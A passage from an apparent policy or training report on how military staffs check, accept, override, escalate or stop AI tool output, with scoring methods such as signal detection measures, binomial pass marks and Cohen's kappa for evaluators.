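Like the fixed rules discussed earlier, the priority list takes a decision away from the staff. In a harder version of the task, the commander could tell the staff only to check what is most dangerous and most doubtful, and the staff would write the list themselves. The evaluator would compare their list with one that experienced officers had made beforehand, allowing for reasonable differences.

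### The record of the check

The record can be short. This invented example covers three checks from the river crossing.

| Time | Claim in the tool's output | Decision it affects | Source | Officer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1410 | The ford is 0.8 metres deep | Route for supply trucks | Engineer report, 0700 today | Capt. Reyes | Contradicted: 1.3 metres |
| 1417 | Six enemy guns are at the quarry | Timing of the crossing | Drone video, 1330 today | Maj. Cole | Supported |
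| 1424 | The riverside school is empty | Strike on a nearby mortar | None found | Maj. Cole | Unresolved |

The form has to include "unresolved" as an acceptable entry. If the only choices are "supported" and "contradicted", an officer who finds no evidence either way will be tempted to write "supported". An officer who truthfully writes "unresolved" has met the duty to record the result, and the staff then has to decide whether to accept, override or escalate the recommendation.

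The officer who made the check should write the entry, because nobody else knows what he or she compared. The computer can add the tool's version and when the officer opened each file. The officer has to write the entry within the six minutes, because an extra minute per entry would leave time for only eight checks in the hour.

Putting a name on each entry may also discourage people from using the tool as an excuse. In his Modern War Institute article, Hay argues that a commander who follows AI advice and is wrong can say that he used the most advanced tool available. That excuse is weaker if the record shows that nobody opened the engineer report.

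A log can prove that someone opened a file at 1410, before the operations officer chose a route. The person may still not have read it attentively, as the Berlin students showed, and the source may not have been independent, since the "engineer report" might contain a paragraph somebody pasted from the tool. The log also can't show whether the officer would have checked without an evaluator in the room, and a staff can fill in a complete log just for appearances. The evaluator should therefore open a few of the listed sources and see whether they support the result in the last column.

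The logs are also useful after the exercise, for example to the responsible AI officer whom CSET wants each unit to appoint. If most of the contradicted claims in a month's logs are about water depths, that officer can ask the commander to add water depths to the priority list.

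## Accepting, overriding or escalating AI output

The three entries in the river-crossing log call for different responses. The staff should override the contradicted depth for the ford and accept the supported claim about the six guns. The entry about the riverside school is still unresolved, and a strike beside the school is too serious to decide by guessing, so the staff should escalate that decision by referring it to someone with more authority or knowledge.

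An override shows that a person did something other than follow the tool, but it is good only if the output was wrong. Suppose two staffs each review forty nominated targets, four of them wrong, and each staff overrides four. If one staff removes the four wrong targets and the other removes four good targets and approves all the wrong ones, both get the same score when evaluators count only overrides. A standard such as "overrides at least four outputs" is even worse when the tool makes no mistakes, because the staff would have to reject sound output to pass.

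### The response table

For each output, the evaluator needs to know whether it was right and what the staff did with it.

| Output | Accepted | Overridden | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance | Costs time, which is reasonable if the staff had good cause to ask |
| Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override | Keeps the error out of the plan until someone senior decides |

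Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that are accepted. Under-reliance is rejecting right output, and its rate is the share of right outputs that are overridden. The denominator matters a great deal when errors are rare. If a staff accepts one of four wrong nominations and overrides nine of 36 right ones, both rates are 25 per cent. As a share of all 40 nominations, over-reliance would look trivial, at 2.5 per cent.

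People have died both when operators relied on faulty automated output and when they rejected correct output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air-defence missile, in which three people died. The automated tracking and identification systems failed, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By that paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

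Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure these errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures and found the definitions still fragmented. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results are a weak guide to how experienced officers behave. Attempts to improve people's reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. The review distinguishes reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. An officer may distrust a tool and still have to use it, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace the table.

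The table scores the staff's response to the AI output, not the staff's final answer. For example, a staff could rightly reject the tool's figure of twelve tanks at a crossroads where a patrol counted two, but then write "twenty" in the plan. The evaluator should record a correct override and, separately, a wrong estimate.

### Recording the officer's own answer first

If the plan contains a wrong figure, the tool may have misled the intelligence officer, or the officer may have believed there were twelve tanks before opening it. To find out which, the evaluator can compare the officer's final answer with a first estimate written before opening the tool, as suggested earlier. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four outcomes that this comparison can distinguish.

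| Officer's first answer | Tool's answer | Officer keeps the first answer | Officer changes to the tool's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

This table omits cases in which the officer and the tool agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out, nobody can infer reliance from them. An officer who keeps an answer that matches the tool's may have weighed the tool's output or ignored it.

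The first answer also supplies a baseline. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses it to compare the results of a person using the tool with those of the person alone, the tool alone and the best possible combination of the two. Suppose an officer judges 70 per cent of nominations correctly without help and 75 per cent with the tool, while the tool alone is correct on 80 per cent. The officer does better with the tool than without it, but would have done better still by accepting all of its output.

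For a GO or a NO-GO, the simpler table probably suits the mission better, since a false tank count does the same damage whether it came first from the person or the AI. The stricter method is more useful for coaching but takes longer, and writing forty first answers could use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. An evaluator could ask for first answers on six important nominations and use the simpler table for the rest.

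People who answer before seeing an AI's advice often stick to their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. People and the AI disagreed at first in about a third of cases. When the AI's contrary advice was wrong, people rejected it 80 per cent of the time, but when it was right, they adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. An evaluator who scored only their responses to planted errors would have rated these people highly, even though they were largely just keeping their first answers.

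### Separating discrimination from suspicion

Signal detection theory can distinguish a staff that recognizes errors from one that merely rejects a lot of output. Psychologists use it to study tasks such as spotting a faint target on a radar screen, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory needs two numbers. *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the staff rejects, and *F* is the share of right outputs that it rejects. If the staff escalates nothing, *H* is one minus the over-reliance rate described earlier, and *F* is the under-reliance rate.

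The two formulas are:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The first result, *d′*, measures how well the staff distinguishes wrong output from right output, and is zero if the staff rejects both equally often. The second, *c*, is negative if the staff leans towards rejecting output and positive if it leans towards accepting it.

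Here are two imaginary crews that each review the same 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 80 | 8 | 40 |
| *H* | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| *F* | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.28 | 0 |
| *d′* | about 2.1 | about 1.6 |
| *c* | 0.22 | −0.82 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 88 | 59 |

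Crew B catches three more errors than Crew A but is worse at telling errors from correct outputs. It rejects half of the tool's correct outputs, and only 19 of its 59 overrides are justified. If Crew A became more suspicious but stayed as good at telling the two apart, it could also catch 19 errors, and the formulas predict that it would reject about 25 correct outputs, compared with Crew B's 40.

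An accuracy score alone misses some of this. Crew A makes 88 correct decisions, but so would a crew that accepted every right output and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of evaluations that measure only accuracy or agreement with the AI, since neither measure shows whether a tool's design has changed how much evidence people want before accepting something.

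The catch rate can mislead too, because a reviewer that rejects almost everything will also catch almost every error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another model's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the other model had supposedly checked its work. The reviewing models caught almost every planted error whatever the account looked like. But as the accounts became more detailed, the most affected model went from rejecting 58 per cent of correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. Language models may not behave like officers in this respect.

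Trainers could usefully record whether each rejection names the actual fault, as Chen and colleagues did in that experiment, where 98 per cent of correct rejections named it. They could also check that each piece of evidence identifies its subject. Many false rejections in the experiment came from evidence that did not identify the restaurant it described, and adding labels reduced them. A patrol report that mentions "the crossroads" when the map shows five could similarly lead a staff to reject a sound target, which would be the trainers' fault.

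A high *d′* is always better than a low one if nothing else changes, but no single value of *c* is right for every task. If accepting a wrong output does more than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, Crew B does less damage than Crew A on these 100 outputs, despite its poorer discrimination. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which applies the theory to weapon systems, explains that the best leaning depends on how common the signal is, on *d′*, and on the ratio of costs and benefits. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong and correct decisions cost nothing, the standard formula is:

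best *c* = (1/*d′*) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of rejecting a right output ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)]

With 20 per cent of outputs wrong, a neutral *c* of zero is best when accepting a wrong output does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Crew A's leaning would be best if it did about 2.5 times as much harm, and Crew B's if it did about 15 times as much. If only 5 per cent of outputs were wrong and the harm ratio were still four, Crew A would do best with a *c* of about 0.7. It would then reject just 4 per cent of right outputs but accept more than a third of wrong ones.

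That result is hard to reconcile with the view that appropriate judgment means catching every error. The evaluator can calculate *d′* from the score sheet, but the best *c* depends on a cost ratio that someone has to choose first. The policy phrase "appropriate human judgment" applies to that choice.

The formulas assume that the staff's impressions of right and wrong output follow two normal curves of equal width, which is only an approximation. A *d′* from obvious errors isn't comparable with one from subtle omissions, so evaluators should compare crews on the same set of outputs. The formulas also fail if *H* or *F* is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and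 1 to the total. A crew that rejects 20 of 20 wrong outputs then gets an *H* of 20.5/21, or 0.976. A single exercise will usually contain too few errors for a reliable *d′*, which also affects where to put the pass mark.

### Evidence from West Point

The most direct military evidence on over-reliance comes from US Army cadets at West Point. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment. They were compared with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

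Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

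On the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3) for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging because a staff officer ought to give more weight to a tool with a good test record.

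The results on under-reliance are much harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to take good advice. But these percentages are not under-reliance rates, because the trials counted include those with wrong advice. The paper describes a filter that keeps only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, yet its total of 516 trials is almost exactly what 236 cadets would produce without that filter (five easy rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice).

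If the total does include every trial, a cadet who started with the right answer, received right advice and kept the answer would be counted as rejecting the advice. That would explain the 229 rejections. About half of the advice was right, so the figure would otherwise mean that cadets rejected almost nine out of ten pieces of good advice. The same way of counting would understate over-reliance, because someone who started with the same wrong answer as the AI could not switch to it. This would affect the public more, since they made more mistakes in practice, so the finding that cadets resisted bad advice better probably still holds.

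It is less clear why the cadets resisted wrong AI advice. The study did not randomly assign people to attend West Point, and the cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent. In the statistical model, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the results don't show that lessons about AI made the difference. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

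The task also differs greatly from planning. A cadet had seconds to look at one picture and could not open another report or ask a superior. A staff officer with six hours can do both, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a trained staff would accept a false estimate from a language model.

In a much larger forerunner of the cadet study, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same kind of aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge to rely on it about the right amount. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for those with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This pattern fits the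 theory, but the main measure was whether people switched, not whether they were right to. People could have a low switching rate because they judged the advice well or because they were stubborn, and a count of overrides has the same problem.

### When to escalate

Neither experiment let people pass the decision to someone else. A staff can nearly always do this, and the difficulty is knowing when. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) offers a simple rule for AI agents, which should ask a human when their chance of being right is below 1 − (penalty for asking ÷ penalty for an error). The same arithmetic works for a captain. If the penalty is one point for interrupting the commander and 20 for a wrong decision, the captain should ask unless at least 95 per cent sure. If the decision is about supply quantities and the penalty for an error is only two points, 50 per cent is enough.

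This rule assumes that the person who answers is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for mistakes by the senior, in this case a more capable AI agent. When the junior has no work left to do, it should ask if its confidence is below the senior's chance of being right minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error. If the commander would be right 90 per cent of the time, the captain in the first example should ask only when less than 85 per cent sure.

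Nobody will do this calculation in a busy headquarters, and people are poor judges of how sure they should be, so the commander can do the thinking beforehand and give the staff a short list of triggers. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) uses a similar list for business software, including insufficient authority, conflicting authorities and risk above a set maximum. The version here uses the earlier conditions for the forty targets near a town.

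| Trigger | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Serious consequences | The target is 300 metres from a hospital | Division, under the 500-metre rule |
| Conflict between sources | Drone video shows guns in a wood, but a patrol there at the same time saw none | The operations officer |
| Use outside tested limits | The tool has nominated a building in the town, and the Army has tested it only in open country | The operations officer, with advice from the responsible AI officer |
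| Lack of authority | A captain is certain that a target is sound, but only the commander may approve it | The commander |

The last row is unrelated to doubt. Because sources often disagree, the conflict trigger should apply only when the officer has looked for another source and still cannot resolve the disagreement.

Escalation also has to happen early enough for the answer to be used. If the commander needs the list at 1600, division takes thirty minutes to answer, and the staff needs ten minutes to change the list, the officer has to ask by 1520. An officer who asks at 1550 will have to submit the list before the answer arrives. The air-defence crew in the earlier example has only twenty seconds, which is too short to escalate and get an answer.

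The message should let the senior officer decide without repeating all the work. For the school in the river-crossing log, Major Cole might send this:

"I need a decision by 1500 on the mortar beside the riverside school. The tool lists the school as empty, but we have found no report that confirms or contradicts this. A drone can film the building by 1450. I recommend leaving the mortar off the target list unless the video shows that nobody is there. If I hear nothing by 1500, the mortar stays off the list."

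Under the last sentence, a lack of response does not count as approval. Leaving the mortar off the list is also risky because it may fire on soldiers crossing the river, so the commander should know the default.

A second opinion does not always prevent an error. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person settled any disagreement. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the first only 47 per cent of the time. People tend to find the same cases difficult, so a captain who is right to doubt the tool could easily lose the argument if the commander sees only two conflicting answers. For the least accurate third of people, the method was 17 points more accurate than direct AI advice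 when the second person came from the most accurate third, but about one point less accurate when the second person was as weak as they were. A staff should therefore refer a technical doubt to someone who knows the subject, even if that person is not the most senior officer available.

Second opinions also take time. In the ten data sets, between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed one, which would be 9 to 20 of the forty targets. A staff that escalated all forty would pass on every error without judging anything. If the commander spent five minutes on each, they would take up three hours and twenty minutes of the six hours available, and the commander would probably read the last few less carefully.

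Scoring has to discourage a staff from escalating every difficult output, which would improve its score if the evaluator left escalated outputs out of *H* and *F*. The study of AI and human teammates left out "not sure" answers, which is harmless when participants gain nothing by giving them. In an exercise, it is better to require every escalation to include a recommendation, as Major Cole's did, and to count that recommendation as an acceptance or a rejection. The evaluator can then record separately how many escalations had a trigger and how many cases with a trigger the staff failed to escalate.

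### Stopping the tool

An override rejects one output, while disengaging the tool means the staff stops relying on it, or on one of its functions, until someone finds out what is wrong. Disengaging is the right response when the errors suggest a common cause, such as an old map, a faulty update or an enemy feeding the tool false data, because correcting the errors one at a time would leave the staff exposed to the next one.

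A staff that stops the tool after every mistake will lose most of its benefit, so the commander should also set a threshold for stopping it. If the tool is normally wrong 5 per cent of the time, a staff that checks ten outputs at random will find three or more errors only about 1 per cent of the time. If the error rate had risen to 30 per cent, the staff would find three or more about 62 per cent of the time. Three errors in ten is therefore a strong reason to stop. The sample must be random, because a staff that checks its most doubtful outputs, as it usually should, will find more errors even when the tool is working normally. Some events, such as evidence that an enemy has altered the tool's data, should be enough to stop it without any count.

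After closing the program, the staff still has the harder job of telling everyone who uses the tool, finding the parts of the plan that already depend on its output, and finishing the work by other means. If the false positions are already on the artillery's target list, closing the program at headquarters will not remove them. Someone must also have the authority to turn the tool back on after a test shows that the fault is gone.

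The evaluator should include a case in which it would be wrong to stop using the tool. One exercise could give the tool an old map that corrupts every position, and another could include a single wrong date in an otherwise sound set of outputs. A staff that disengages the tool both times has learned to react to any error without judging how much of the output it affects. In the second exercise, that means rejecting dozens of correct outputs because of one wrong date.

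### A standard for each response

The drafts below are for the staff with forty nominations and six hours. The numbers are examples that a drafter would need to adjust to the tool and the mission.

| Response | Draft standard |
|---|---|
| Accept | "The staff accepts an output only if it falls within the tool's tested uses and the checks on the commander's priority list support it. The staff does not reject an output that meets both conditions unless an officer names a source that contradicts it." |
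| Override | "Within ten minutes of finding that a current source contradicts an output, and after resolving the conflict, the responsible officer rejects or corrects the output, names the fault and the source, and tells everyone who has already used it." |
| Escalate | "When a trigger on the commander's list applies, the officer refers the output to the person with authority to decide, early enough for the answer to change the plan. The report gives the question, the evidence, a recommendation, a deadline and the default. The officer decides all other outputs without referring them." |
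| Disengage | "When three of ten outputs in a random check are wrong, the operations officer stops the staff's use of the affected function within five minutes and identifies every part of the plan that relies on it. The staff delivers the target list by the original deadline without that function." |

Under each draft, an operator can get a NO-GO for doing too much or too little, although for disengagement the evaluator has to look for a stop without a trigger. The override standard also covers the operator in the earlier example who declined a target while looking at the wrong screen. The refusal might be correct, but the operator would get a NO-GO for being unable to name the fault in the output.

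## Setting the pass mark

An evaluator using the draft standards for accepting, overriding, escalating and disengaging will finish an exercise with a list of GOs and NO-GOs. Few staffs will avoid NO-GOs entirely, so someone has to decide beforehand how many a staff can get and still pass.

### Scoring the process or the outcome

The target-list standard covers both a process (comparing each nomination with a separate report) and an outcome (recommending the right targets). The mission depends on outcomes, but they are partly luck. In the river crossing, the captain who discovers that the ford is too deep may send the trucks over a bridge, which enemy guns then hit. The decision was still good given the information available. Another captain may never open the engineer report but still get the trucks through the ford because the water has dropped since morning. If ten decisions each have a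 90 per cent chance of turning out well, all ten will do so only 35 per cent of the time.

Planted errors remove much of this luck. Trainers know which nominations were faulty and which report exposed them, so the evaluator can score the decision without waiting to see what the simulated enemy does next.

Scoring only the process can let a trainee pass with the wrong judgment. An unofficial draft set of outlines from March 2026 is for the Maven Smart System, a data platform with AI tools. In one task, the trainee asks an AI tool a question and states whether the answer is "reasonable or suspect", but none of the five performance measures covers whether the trainee was right.

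Good process and good results tend to go together, though not closely. In *Validation and Evaluation of Army Aviation Collective Performance Measures* (Bink, Dean and colleagues, 2014), experienced pilots rated helicopter teams in simulators on up to 115 behaviours. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with mission results such as targets destroyed and aircraft lost, and so accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in those results. The true link could be weaker, because the pilots who gave the ratings also recorded the results, or stronger, because the results were crude measures of teamwork.

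The evaluator should therefore keep the two scores separate.

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Staff made the required check | GO on both | The staff needs practice in interpreting reports |
| Staff skipped the check | The staff was lucky or already knew the answer, and still gets a NO-GO for the process | The staff needs practice in checking |

### What a score out of ten can show

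Suppose trainers plant ten errors and set the pass mark at eight. A staff that would catch 60 per cent of such errors in the long run can still have a good day. If *p* is the staff's true catch rate, the probability of catching exactly *k* of *n* errors is:

*n*!/[*k*!(*n* − *k*)!] × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The 60 per cent staff has a 12.1 per cent chance of making eight catches, 4.0 per cent of making nine and 0.6 per cent of making ten, so it passes about 17 per cent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer tests.

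| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that a staff with a 60% catch rate passes | Chance that a staff with a 90% catch rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 4% |

In *Dichotomous decisions based on dichotomously scored items*, Mellenbergh, Koppelaar and van der Linden used this binomial model to estimate how many psychology students a statistics test had wrongly passed or failed. The number depends on who takes the test and on its length. If half of all staffs are weak, catching 60 per cent of errors, and the other half catch 90 per cent, about 15 per cent of those that pass the ten-error test will be weak. If four in five staffs are weak, 42 per cent of those that pass will be.

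Showing that a staff is very good requires testing it on many more errors. Even a staff that catches ten out of ten could have a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that its miss rate is below 10 per cent, the staff has to catch 29 errors in a row, because a staff that missed exactly 10 per cent would do that only 4.7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If it misses one, it has to catch 45 of 46. A good staff would often fail this test, since one that catches 95 per cent of errors would catch 29 in a row only 23 per cent of the time.

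All these figures assume that the errors are independent and equally hard to catch, which is unlikely in a real exercise. Suppose the ten errors come in five pairs, each pair from a different outdated map, and the staff always catches or misses both errors in a pair. The test then has only five independent items, and the weak staff's chance of passing rises from 17 to 34 per cent. Catching one error also makes a staff more suspicious of the next.

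The difficulty of the errors matters even more. A staff might catch 90 per cent of false facts but only 30 per cent of omitted constraints. With a pass mark of eight out of ten, it would pass a test of ten false facts 93 per cent of the time and almost never pass a test of ten omissions. An outline that sets this mark therefore has to specify the mix of errors too.

The mix depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *Determining Test Length to Control for False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates* (Wilcox, 1980) distinguishes the probability of getting a typical item right from the probability of having acquired a typical skill. A staff that catches eight false facts and misses two omissions has caught 80 per cent of the errors but only one of the two types. For AI output, a drafter should probably require the staff to catch at least one error of each important type as well as a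 minimum total.

### Units that train a few times a year

A brigade staff that has one or two large exercises a year will not meet 29 carefully designed errors. One solution is to pool results from several events. Four events with five errors each give 20 errors, and a combined pass mark of 16 has the low error rates in the last row of the table above. Scoring each event separately at four out of five works much worse. The 60 per cent staff would pass at least one of the four events 81 per cent of the time, while the 90 per cent staff would fail at least one 29 per cent of the time. Pooling only makes sense if the staff and the tool stay roughly the same, so a unit should start a new count after a major model update or when many of its officers leave.

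Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Under the U.S. Army's training manual, units retrain and re-evaluate a task until they meet the standard. That is sensible for training, but a staff that catches 60 per cent of errors and learns nothing between attempts would have a 42 per cent chance of passing the ten-error test at least once in three tries. With 20 new errors in each retest and a pass mark of 16, the chance would be 25 per cent.

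Short simulator runs can supply more errors, and the manual recommends simulations partly because they allow unlimited repetition. Short runs also make a sequential test practical, in which the evaluator reviews the score after every error and stops once the result is clear. One standard version is designed to keep both kinds of mistake at about 5 per cent. It passes a staff that catches the first eight errors, fails one that misses three of the first five, and continues testing staffs in between. The test needs about 13 errors on average for the 90 per cent staff and 10 for the 60 per cent staff, instead of a fixed 20. But a run with an error every few minutes tests whether officers can find errors when they expect them, not whether they would look for them on an ordinary day.

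The remaining option is to make a few measures critical and accept a coarse score. If a staff has to catch two critical errors, one that catches 60 per cent of errors passes 36 per cent of the time, and one that catches 90 per cent fails 19 per cent of the time. This measures skill poorly, but it can still be the right rule for an error such as a missing hospital, because nobody should call a staff trained after it has approved that target. Officers and sergeants in Foo's survey also strongly preferred GO/NO-GO to numbers for sub-steps, though they had no clear preference for the larger steps. An outline could therefore use GO/NO-GO for each check and a number for the share of errors caught.

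A unit with little time should probably make one or two measures critical, pool the other results over the year, and use simulator runs for practice. The commander would then have a firm reason to fail the staff and a catch rate that becomes more reliable with each event.

### When evaluators disagree

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator marks everything correctly. If the evaluator gets 10 per cent of the marks wrong, in either direction, the 90 per cent staff fails the ten-error test 26 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent. The 60 per cent staff's chance of passing falls only from 17 to 14 per cent.

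Trainers can check for this problem by having two evaluators score the same staff. In an invented example, each evaluator gives a GO on 32 of 40 measures.

| | Evaluator B: GO | Evaluator B: NO-GO |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A: GO | 29 | 3 |
| Evaluator A: NO-GO | 3 | 5 |

They agree on 34 of the 40 measures, or 17 in every 20. That is 85 per cent, but two evaluators who each gave GOs at random to 80 per cent of the measures would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

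κ = (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the scale that Bink and colleagues use, 0.53 is "moderate". The evaluators agreed on only five of the eleven measures that at least one of them marked as failed, which matters a great deal if any of the other six is critical.

Raw agreement is even less informative when the staff is good. If two evaluators each give 38 GOs and two NO-GOs, but give the NO-GOs on different measures, they agree on 90 per cent of the measures and on none of the failures. Kappa is then slightly below zero.

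Evidence on rater agreement from real military teams is mixed. In Bink and colleagues' helicopter study, two or three pilots rated each of 15 missions at the same time, using five-point scales with half points and behaviour descriptions at several points. They gave exactly the same rating 29 per cent of the time and were within one point 72 per cent of the time. Kappa was 0.13 for exact agreement and 0.66 for agreement within one point. Agreement within one point is less reassuring if one point separates a pass from a fail.

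Agreement also varied with the behaviour. Ratings of whether the second aircraft's crew confirmed that it had detected the target were within one point of each other 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 50 per cent for whether the team considered the ground commander's intent and 45 per cent for whether it discussed changes to the mission. The researchers removed both of these measures from the final list, along with three others that had low agreement. Low agreement was not limited to judgment, since one of those three covered a plain radio message about the position of friendly troops. Each of these percentages also comes from only 8 to 11 pairs of ratings. Still, an Army school that dropped every measure its evaluators disagreed about could easily lose the ones closest to judgment.

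Better preparation might save some of them. The raters generally had no more than five minutes of training before a mission, and unit leaders often redirected their attention during the mission. Before an exercise, evaluators could separately score a recording of another staff, then discuss each difference in their scores. During the exercise, two evaluators should score every critical measure without conferring. Wording matters too, since evaluators will disagree more about whether a staff "considers the engineer report" than about whether it "states the depth given in the engineer report before choosing the route".

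### Where the threshold could come from

This arithmetic is no reason to set the mark at eight rather than seven or nine. One natural baseline is how well the staff does without the tool. If a staff working by hand produces target lists with one wrong target in forty, the same staff should do at least as well with AI, unless the commander has agreed to trade some accuracy for speed. This baseline can be demanding, since the Berlin students who worked without an aid did much better on the final fault than those whose aid was wrong. To find its own baseline, a unit has to run two equally hard scenarios, and if its staff plans badly by hand, the pass mark will be low.

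Another way to set the pass mark is to test experienced staffs. If five of them catch seven, eight, eight, nine and ten errors from the same set, a mark of nine would fail three of them. Trainers could also test some inexperienced staffs and put the mark where it best separates the two groups. But experience in planning is different from experience in overseeing a language model, and the Army may have few staffs with both.

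Experts can also estimate the mark without taking the test. In the Angoff method, they estimate the probability that a minimally competent person would answer each question correctly, then add the probabilities to get the pass mark. In *A predictive validation study of criterion-referenced tests for the certification of soldiers*, McDaniels studied this method in specialist military courses, using estimates from 36 instructors and 36 specialists.

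For ten planted errors, a panel might estimate a 90 per cent chance of catching each of three false facts, 80 per cent for each of three items of stale data, 70 per cent for each of two invented sources and 40 per cent for each of two omitted constraints. These add up to 7.3 errors, which has to be rounded to a pass mark of seven or eight. If the errors are equally hard, a staff that catches 60 per cent of errors on average passes 38 per cent of the time with a mark of seven and 17 per cent with a mark of eight. The panel's estimates are guesses until somebody compares them with real performance, as McDaniels did by comparing classroom scores with supervisors' ratings and later test scores.

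A pass mark based on the risk the commander accepts has the clearest connection to "appropriate". Suppose a tool produces lists of forty nominations and 5 per cent are wrong, an average of two errors per list. If the commander will accept no more than one uncaught error in every ten lists, the staff can miss one error in 20, so they need a catch rate of 95 per cent. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to catch 59 errors in a row. If only 1 per cent of nominations were wrong, a catch rate of 75 per cent would meet the same limit.

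A better tool therefore justifies a lower pass mark, which is a problem because people also miss more errors when errors are rare. The calculation also depends on the tool's error rate, which may be much higher in a town than in the tests. But this method requires the commander to state how much harm is acceptable, while the other methods leave that decision to whoever chooses the baseline or the expert crews. Accepted risk is probably the best basis for critical measures. Unaided performance can set a minimum for the other measures, and expert crews can show whether either mark is achievable.

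### Who sets the mark

The Army school that writes an outline also approves it, according to the U.S. Army's announcement of its 2025 training circular. The school therefore controls the standard, and an evaluator cannot lower it for a tired staff. But the unit's commander, who makes the final assessment, can set a higher training goal.

Under the U.S. Army's manual, unit commanders also set the criteria for certifying their own trainers and leaders. A brigade commander could therefore require officers to catch 16 of 20 errors in a simulator before they review AI nominations in an exercise. The commander would not have to wait for a school to revise an outline.

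The school sets the pass mark before anyone knows the mission, so the mark can't easily account for how much risk is acceptable in a given operation. The school could publish a minimum and list the measures that are always critical, and the commander responsible for an operation could raise the mark for targets near civilians or for a tool with little testing. A commander who wants to go below the minimum should need approval from the next level up, because the unit's rating also reflects on the commander.

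## A worked outline for a brigade staff planning with a language model

The invented outline below covers one complete task. A brigade staff has 12 hours to plan an attack. It uses a language model to draft estimates of the situation and propose courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from.

### How staffs already use language models

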